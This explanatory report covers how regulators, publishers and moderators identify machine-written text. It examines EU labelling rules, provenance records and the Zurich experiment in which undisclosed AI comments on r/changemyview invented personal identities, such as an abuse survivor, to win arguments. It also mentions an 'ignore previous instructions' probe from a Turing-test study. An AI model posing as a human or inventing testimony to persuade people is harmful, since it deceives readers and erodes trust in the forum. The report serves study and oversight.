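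Following the code is one way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the time of Anthropic's announcement. Organisations that have not signed must show that their own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from regulators. For text in a PDF or Word file, signatories must add both a watermark and a signed note in the file's metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it has nowhere to store a note.

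According to the European Commission, the marking duty does not cover computer code, messages that only other machines will read, or an AI agent's intermediate reasoning. The law therefore doesn't guarantee a mark on a chain of thought that someone later copies into a document.

Publishers must use a visible label to tell readers when they have used AI to generate or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, health or science. The provider's hidden watermark doesn't meet this duty, because readers can't see it. The duty began on 2 August, with no extra time for older systems, and it also applies to text that a model wrote before that date if the publisher released it afterwards.

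Much of the writing that worries overseers falls outside this second duty. An exam answer or a confidential referee report reaches only a few people, so it doesn't count as published. Novels are exempt too. The Act also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private citizen can post a chatbot's political argument on a forum without a label.

Under the largest exception, a publisher needs no label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a named person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. As Stan points out, a fully machine-written article can therefore lawfully appear without a label. The *Wall Street Journal* could have relied on this exception for Druckenmiller's article if EU law had applied and its editors had checked the substance.

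The idea behind this is reasonable, since readers may have less need to know who drafted an article if a competent person has checked it and will answer for its errors. But this holds only if the person did check it.

### How anyone would verify the review

Under the European Commission's standard, reviewers must examine the substance of the text, have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts. Spelling corrections, automated review and quick approval don't count. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the exception no longer applies.

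The European Commission's code requires much less evidence. Publishers outside the regulated media must keep a policy that names the person responsible and describes the staff and procedures behind their reviews, but they don't have to document the review of any particular article. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. A regulator asking about one article could therefore receive a sound policy and an editor's name, but no evidence that the editor had read the article.

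A watermark test can't fill this gap. It could show the regulator that Claude probably wrote much of an unlabelled article, but the mark would be there whether or not an editor had checked the article. An invented quotation in the text suggests that nobody checked the facts, but a lack of errors may just mean that the model made none.

Staffing figures may be more useful. If a website publishes 300 articles a day and employs two editors for eight hours each, the editors have about three minutes per article. They could read a short article in that time but could hardly check its sources. Since the code already asks publishers to describe their staffing, a regulator could do this calculation without seeing any individual records.

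A regulator could go further by choosing a few articles at random and asking the editors what they had checked and changed. Saved drafts and notes would support their answers, while a log that records only a click on "approved" would add little. Publishers could also add articles with known errors to the editors' queue and count how many errors the editors catch. Editors might miss many of them, since scientific referees have done badly on the same kind of test.

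Requiring more records has drawbacks. Detailed editing notes can reveal a newspaper's confidential sources, which the code explicitly protects along with editorial independence. Small publishers would also struggle to document every decision. A sensible compromise might be to require detailed records only from publishers whose output looks implausibly large for their staff.

### Records of how a text came about

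Other evidence concerns the writer or the writing process, so it can help even when the text has no watermark. But this evidence can be genuine even if a model produced the reasoning.

| Evidence | What a genuine record shows | How a model's reasoning can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| Writing-process log | Someone entered and revised this text at these times | The writer copies an answer from another screen |
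| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key signed this exact file | The holder signs a model's text |
| Authenticated account | Someone with the login submitted the text | The user pastes in a model's text |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | The account belongs to a distinct real person | That person pastes in a model's text |

A writing-process log can range from a few saved versions to a record of every keystroke. NeurIPS asked some accused authors for version histories, and the foundation behind the Commonwealth short-story prize examined drafts and notes. The content of the changes matters more than the time spent typing, because anyone can retype a chatbot's essay slowly. A log that shows the writer trying an argument, finding a counterexample and abandoning the claim is better evidence of thinking, but it isn't conclusive, because a model can also write a series of imperfect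 drafts. Supervision removes most of this doubt, because an invigilator can see whether the student has a second screen.

Logs work best if the institution asks for them before the work begins, so that honest writers know to keep them. But recording every keystroke is intrusive, and it captures sentences the writer decided not to share.

A digital signature is much harder to fake. Software reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even a comma. The signer uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the file. Anthropic uses this method for images and some other files, attaching a signed note that Claude made or processed the file. Anyone can check the note with a free tool, but taking a screenshot or saving the file in another format can remove it.

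A signature protects a statement from tampering but doesn't make it true, so an author who signs "I wrote this myself" may still be lying. A trusted timestamp proves only that a text existed by a certain date, but that can be useful. A text timestamped in 2019, for example, can't have come from ChatGPT. ICLR's 2027 policy asks reviewers who use a model to provide the assessment they wrote before using it, and a timestamp could help confirm that they wrote the assessment first.

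Authenticated accounts establish who is responsible for a text, and they let a moderator examine many of a user's posts together. They don't show who was using the account, since people can share or sell a password. The user may not even exist, as with the invented students in the University of Reading's exams.

Proof-of-personhood credentials address that last problem. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, perhaps by examining an identity document or meeting them. In privacy-preserving designs, the holder can prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The website can detect when someone tries to open a second account with the same credential, but can't track the holder on other websites.

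Requiring a separate credential for each name would make it harder for one operator to post 500 comments under 500 names. Some people would probably sell or lend their credentials, so the protection depends partly on the price of obtaining one and how quickly the issuer can cancel it if it is misused. It also depends on the issuer, which could exclude people without documents or issue credentials to people who don't exist.

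A personhood check would have stopped Reading's invented students, but not a real student who pasted in the same answers. It also would not have stopped the ICML reviewers caught by the hidden phrases, because as far as anyone knows they were all real people.

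## Persuasion and moderation in online debate

Forum moderators usually know less about the people they oversee than universities or conferences do. Reddit has many thousands of forums. Most of its users post under invented names, and volunteers enforce each forum's rules. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted machine-written comments in one forum, r/changemyview, to see whether the comments could change people's minds.

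### The experiment

Almost four million people belong to r/changemyview. Someone posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to anyone whose argument changes their view. Direct replies must challenge the opinion in some way. The forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI text.

The researchers remain anonymous, but their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced the comments. They randomly assigned each post to one of three methods. In the generic method, a model was given only the post. In the personalised method, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the writing model used those guesses. The community-aligned method used a version of GPT-4o the researchers had trained on comments that earned deltas. For all three methods, the software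 generated 16 replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and one of the researchers' accounts posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Many comments relied on invented personal histories. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a surrogate mother, and another a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

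In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators later released. They found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience. The Decoder suggests that the invented identities came from the personalised method. But random assignment should have given that method only about a third of the posts, so some of the identities probably came from the other two methods.

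Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 93% of the covert accounts' comments disagreed with the poster and 75% appealed to outside sources. They regard this as typical of the covert accounts because human comments in earlier studies of the forum did both much less. However, those human comments came from different threads, and the forum requires direct replies to disagree with the poster, so a moderator who treated disagreement as a sign of AI would suspect almost everyone who followed the rules.

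### Who noticed

According to the draft, no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments, but some may have had suspicions they didn't feel free to post. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure users that they could discuss fake accounts there without breaking the forum's Rule 3.

The moderators hadn't noticed either. The AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement, in which they explain that the researchers told them about the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed date the researchers' message to 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the forum on 26 April.

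Reddit itself did better, removing 21 of the 34 accounts that the researchers disclosed, according to Alpert and Adams (2025) in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*. Alpert and Adams say the order of events is unclear, but the moderators' announcement shows that the researchers' list already separated the accounts Reddit had removed from the 13 still active. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, said the company hadn't known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Reddit therefore seems to have caught most of the accounts without knowing who was running them or why.

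It is unclear how Reddit caught the fake accounts. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, Lee said that Reddit had detected "many of these fake accounts", but he didn't say how. The text of the comments may have played some part. The detection rate of 21 out of 34 fake accounts also doesn't measure how many real people's accounts the same methods removed.

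### Whether the comments were more persuasive than people's

The draft reports that the machine-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The ranges in the table allow for chance variation.

| | Comments that earned a delta | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

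The researchers assigned posts to the three methods at random, so the comparison between the methods is fairly trustworthy. Profiling the posters made no detectable difference. The model trained on the forum's successful comments did worst, so sounding more like a member of the forum apparently didn't make a comment more persuasive.

The comparison with people is much weaker because no humans answered posts under the same conditions in the experiment. The 3% is an average over everyone's direct replies, including careless ones, while the software posted only the best of 16 attempts. The draft also includes a better comparison, with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised comments earned deltas at a higher rate than 99% of those users did. But the software also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, and the users had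 not.

The researchers also discarded every post that someone later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. People who delete their posts may be less likely to have changed their minds. If the three groups were about equal in size, the remaining posts produced about 70 deltas, or 15%. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the rate over all 1,061 would be 7%. The Decoder's totals, which come from a later or broader count, give a rate of 8% of comments. These lower rates are still above 3%, but a fair comparison would have to treat deleted posts the same way when measuring people's rate.

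A delta is also an imperfect measure of persuasion. Posters on r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, unlike most people who come across a political message, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone's new opinion lasted. Alpert and Adams add that some of the posters may have been bots themselves. If a poster awards a delta to someone who falsely claims to have survived the crime under discussion, it may reflect the false testimony more than the argument.

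The researchers never published a full paper, so outsiders can't check most of this. The experiment is good evidence that machine-written comments can win over some people in a real debate, but not that they do so several times as often as a capable human would.

### Objections and the university's response

The main ethical objection is that the researchers experimented on people who hadn't agreed to take part. They also profiled those people from their posting histories, and falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent. The moderators say the ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

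The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that they had checked every comment for harm. The second claim is hard to reconcile with some of the comments, including one cited by The Decoder in which an account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone there. That method is a good alternative for comparing the quality of arguments, but it couldn't have shown whether unsuspecting users would notice machine-written comments, because OpenAI's testers knew they were taking part in a study. Even so, the value of an answer doesn't entitle researchers to deceive users to get it, and the moderators say they would have refused permission.

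The experiment also harmed the forum as a whole. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether the forum can still serve its purpose if members don't trust that they are talking to people.

The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. The university later told 404 Media that the commission had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university promised stricter review and said it would consult online communities before such experiments in future. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

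### What Reddit's moderators look for

Moderators of r/changemyview already had ways to look for AI. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 moderators of forums that restrict AI text, including this one, for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023). Twelve of them looked for patterns in the text, such as particular phrases. Six considered the account's history and behaviour, four looked for departures from the forum's usual style, and four for factual errors.

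The interviewed moderators didn't trust detectors much. One from r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short fiction, had found that a detector flagged every poem. A moderator of r/changemyview used detectors as one of several pieces of evidence and always tried to talk to the user. This moderator was suspicious when someone's post read very differently from their later replies.

That check would have done little against the Zurich accounts. The archive contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never commented more than once in the same thread. They also posted too little to attract attention, about three comments a week each if all 34 were active throughout.

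Other regularities appear only across many comments. Half of the archived comments were between 200 and 256 words long, which is a narrow range for an online argument. A single comment of 226 words isn't suspicious, but an account that always argues at that length and rarely answers replies might be worth a closer look. Moderators should check how many human accounts do the same before banning anyone on this basis.

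Behaviour can also connect accounts whose writing looks unrelated. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined a social network built for AI agents, where four accounts had posted 32% of about 406,000 comments. The timing and volume of the comments, among other evidence, pointed to a single human operator. The four accounts typically responded within 12 minutes, compared with 2.4 hours for others. Their comments were also more varied than those of other accounts, so a moderator looking for repetitive text would have focused on the wrong accounts. But four accounts that post a total of about 130,000 comments are much easier to find than 34 that post a total of 1,783.

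Volunteer moderators often can't see the evidence they would need. A moderator of r/news told Lloyd and colleagues that Reddit's staff have much more sophisticated tools than moderators do. If the Zurich accounts shared a network address or registration pattern, for example, Reddit might have been able to see it, while the moderators saw only usernames and comments. Forums would benefit if platforms warned moderators about linked accounts, even without revealing the private data behind the warnings.

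Clear rules against AI text seem to help with people who mean well. Seven of the 15 moderators said their forums had less AI text after introducing such rules, although nobody measured this independently. In 2023, about 4% of forums had these rules, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. Rules don't stop people who intend to deceive. The Zurich researchers, for example, knew they were breaking one.

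### What Wikipedia's editors look for

English Wikipedia has a stricter rule. Since March 2026 it has banned using language models to write or rewrite articles, except to copy-edit one's own writing or translate from Wikipedia in another language. Editors can attach a warning to an article they suspect and give a reason.

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 of these warnings from October 2024 to September 2026, about half of which included a reason. They compared the reasons with a survey of students in Vermont. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of opinion, while the Wikipedia editors associated it with enthusiasm and promotional language. Both groups were suspicious of writing that seemed wrong for its setting; a neutral tone, for example, is odd in a conversation between friends but correct in an encyclopedia.

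Both groups may be right about the texts they usually see, since a model's style varies with its instructions. But judging by style will also lead them to suspect newcomers who haven't yet learned how a community's members write. A fan's first article about a favourite band will probably sound promotional whether or not the fan used a model.

The editors' reasons have also become less informative. In December 2025, about 80% of the reasons mentioned something in the text. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and most referred only to outside evidence, usually the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI writing. About a quarter of all reasons consisted only of a link to that noticeboard. This could be an improvement if the discussions there draw on everything the accused editor has written. But anyone who gets such a warning has to find the discussion before they can respond.

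Morgenstern and colleagues didn't measure how often the editors were right. Three people placed about 70% of the warnings, so a bad habit shared by those three would affect thousands of articles.

### When the judge can ask questions

A moderator who talks to a suspected user has an advantage over someone with only a finished text. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) tested how much questions help. A judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, each trying to seem human, and after five minutes said which was the person. The participants were 126 students and 158 people recruited online, and they played 1,023 rounds.

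Some of the models received only brief instructions to pass as human. Others were also told to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges mistook each machine for the human, including ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

| | Chosen as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, playing a character | 56% |
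| Llama 3.1 405B, brief instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, brief instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o, brief instructions | 21% |

The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human much more often than the 50% expected from guessing, so its messages must have differed from the human ones in some way that the judges consistently misread. Judges who learned their results after every round might eventually have corrected this mistake, as some of the Czech readers did with written passages.

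The judges mostly made small talk or asked about opinions and feelings. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the other side to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. People who frequently used chatbots were no better at the test. The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, whereas a moderator can take longer, ask about an account's earlier comments and check the answers.

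These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Newer models might be better at playing a character, and judges might know more about how to make them break character. Either way, a convincing five-minute chat is poor evidence that a person runs an account.

### Whether labels weaken a message

Even if a platform could identify and label every machine-written comment, the labels would protect readers from persuasion only if they made the comments less convincing.

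Labels seem to reduce trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI lowered trust even among people who already suspected it. But a reader may trust a writer less for using AI and still be persuaded by the argument.

Labelling a political message as AI-written could even make it more persuasive. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025), a summary of research at Stanford, raises the possibility that people find an argument more credible from AI than from a human they would normally tune out. A conservative might listen to a chatbot's case for a carbon tax but dismiss the same case from a progressive activist. If so, readers still have a right to know when AI wrote a message, but labelling can't be relied on to make them harder to persuade.

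Someone running a covert campaign has no reason to label model-generated text. Jaidka and Ahmed cite a 2024 report that OpenAI had stopped five attempts to use its models for deceptive activity. They note that operators of such campaigns have used models to write comments and invent personas, sometimes without gaining any traction. This is limited evidence about the danger, because the campaigns that companies find may be less skilful than the ones they miss.

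The Zurich experiment gives a more precise but incomplete picture of what a small covert campaign can achieve. In four months, its 34 accounts earned 137 deltas and more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. That is a small effect in a forum of almost four million people, but deltas mostly show the effect on people who posted opinions, and many more people read the discussions without commenting. A larger campaign would cost little more to write, although its operator would need more accounts and would give the platform more behaviour to analyse.

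### False identities, false crowds and false claims

How much a forum gains from identifying AI depends on the harm it wants to prevent. When a comment in a debate about sentencing includes "I was abused as a child", readers treat the statement as testimony. If a model made it up, readers have been misled even if every argument in the comment is sound. Knowing whether a model wrote the comment would help, but it wouldn't settle whether the claim is true, because people also invent experiences, and a real survivor might ask a model to help describe a painful memory.

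A regulator who reads public comments needs to know how many people support a view, and a detector of machine prose cannot show this. Suppose 10,000 comments arrive on a proposed rule. One operator may have generated all of them, or 10,000 citizens may each have asked a chatbot to word an opinion they really hold. Even a perfect detector would flag both sets equally. The regulator could distinguish them using evidence that links the accounts or the personhood credentials described earlier, but both methods would fail if someone paid 10,000 real people to submit comments.

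False claims are different because a reader can check them without knowing who or what wrote them. Identifying AI-written text would miss false claims written by people and cast doubt on true claims worded by a model.

Some evidence suggests that readers can judge claims without identifying their source. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, gave each of 99 Polish students one of three GPT-4 conversations about exercise and mental health. The students rated the accurate conversation 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, and the two with false claims 3.7 and 3.4. The same model wrote all three, so the students must have been reacting to the content. Students who were more aware of the limits of their knowledge gave the false conversations lower ratings but were no better at recognising that AI was involved.

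But the students didn't reliably rate the wildest claims, such as electromagnetic fields from muscles realigning the nerves, below the more moderate ones. They also weren't clearly less willing to share the false conversations. Real misinformation may also be harder to recognise. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) reports on two large studies in which chatbots changed people's political opinions mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it fabricated, rather than by tailoring arguments to them. This fits the Zurich result, in which profiling the posters made no detectable difference. A moderator can check one statistic fairly quickly but would struggle to check 20 in every comment.

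To reduce false claims, a forum might therefore do better to require sources or limit how many comments a new account can post. Both rules would apply equally to people and machines, so moderators would not have to guess which had written a comment.

### Real people under suspicion

Moderators who become more suspicious will also accuse more people who write their own posts. Amazon customers already do this to authors. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examined 863 reviews that gave a bestseller three stars or fewer. A model labelled 38 of them as accusing the author of using AI, though a closer reading found that two of those made no such accusation.

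Two of the other 36 accusations were certainly wrong, because they concerned books from 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Seven gave no evidence. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more often that a book was shallow or badly presented, so "AI-generated" may sometimes just be a way to call writing dull. Six accusations concerned study guides for computer-security certificates. These guides are formulaic because they follow the exam's published objectives.

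For four books, more than one reviewer made the accusation and there was concrete evidence, such as an author nobody could trace or machine-made pictures. This is much better evidence than a reviewer's dislike of the prose, although reviewers can read one another's accusations before adding their own.

The suspicion was rare except in critical reviews of books about generative AI, where 13 of 37 expressed it. It had no visible effect on sales rank, but these were all bestsellers, which can survive a few hostile reviews more easily than an unknown author's book.

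Practice at spotting AI can increase suspicion. On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, people try to work out whether pictures and videos are real. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the forum's collective verdicts with the answers the posters later supplied. The forum was right about 72% of 285 items, but it mistook 33% of the real ones for AI. The odds of that mistake grew by about 16% a month over the year of the study. If one item in ten were AI-generated and the error rates stayed the same, only about a fifth of the items the forum called AI would actually be AI-generated. These results may not apply to text, but moderators who mostly see suspicious posts could easily develop the same bias.

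Accusing someone of using AI can also be a way to avoid their argument. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a short exchange about ghosting, which means ending a relationship by no longer replying. One person said it was never acceptable. The other said it wasn't ideal but some situations were more complicated, and got the reply "this feels very chatgpt". Some students looked for signs of AI in the answer, but others took the remark as a way of dismissing the person's position.

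Students in the same survey also suspected AI when a text expressed an opinion that they thought no real person would hold. This is a particularly bad test for r/changemyview, where people come to defend opinions that most others find strange or offensive. A moderator who used it would remove some of the people the forum most needs.
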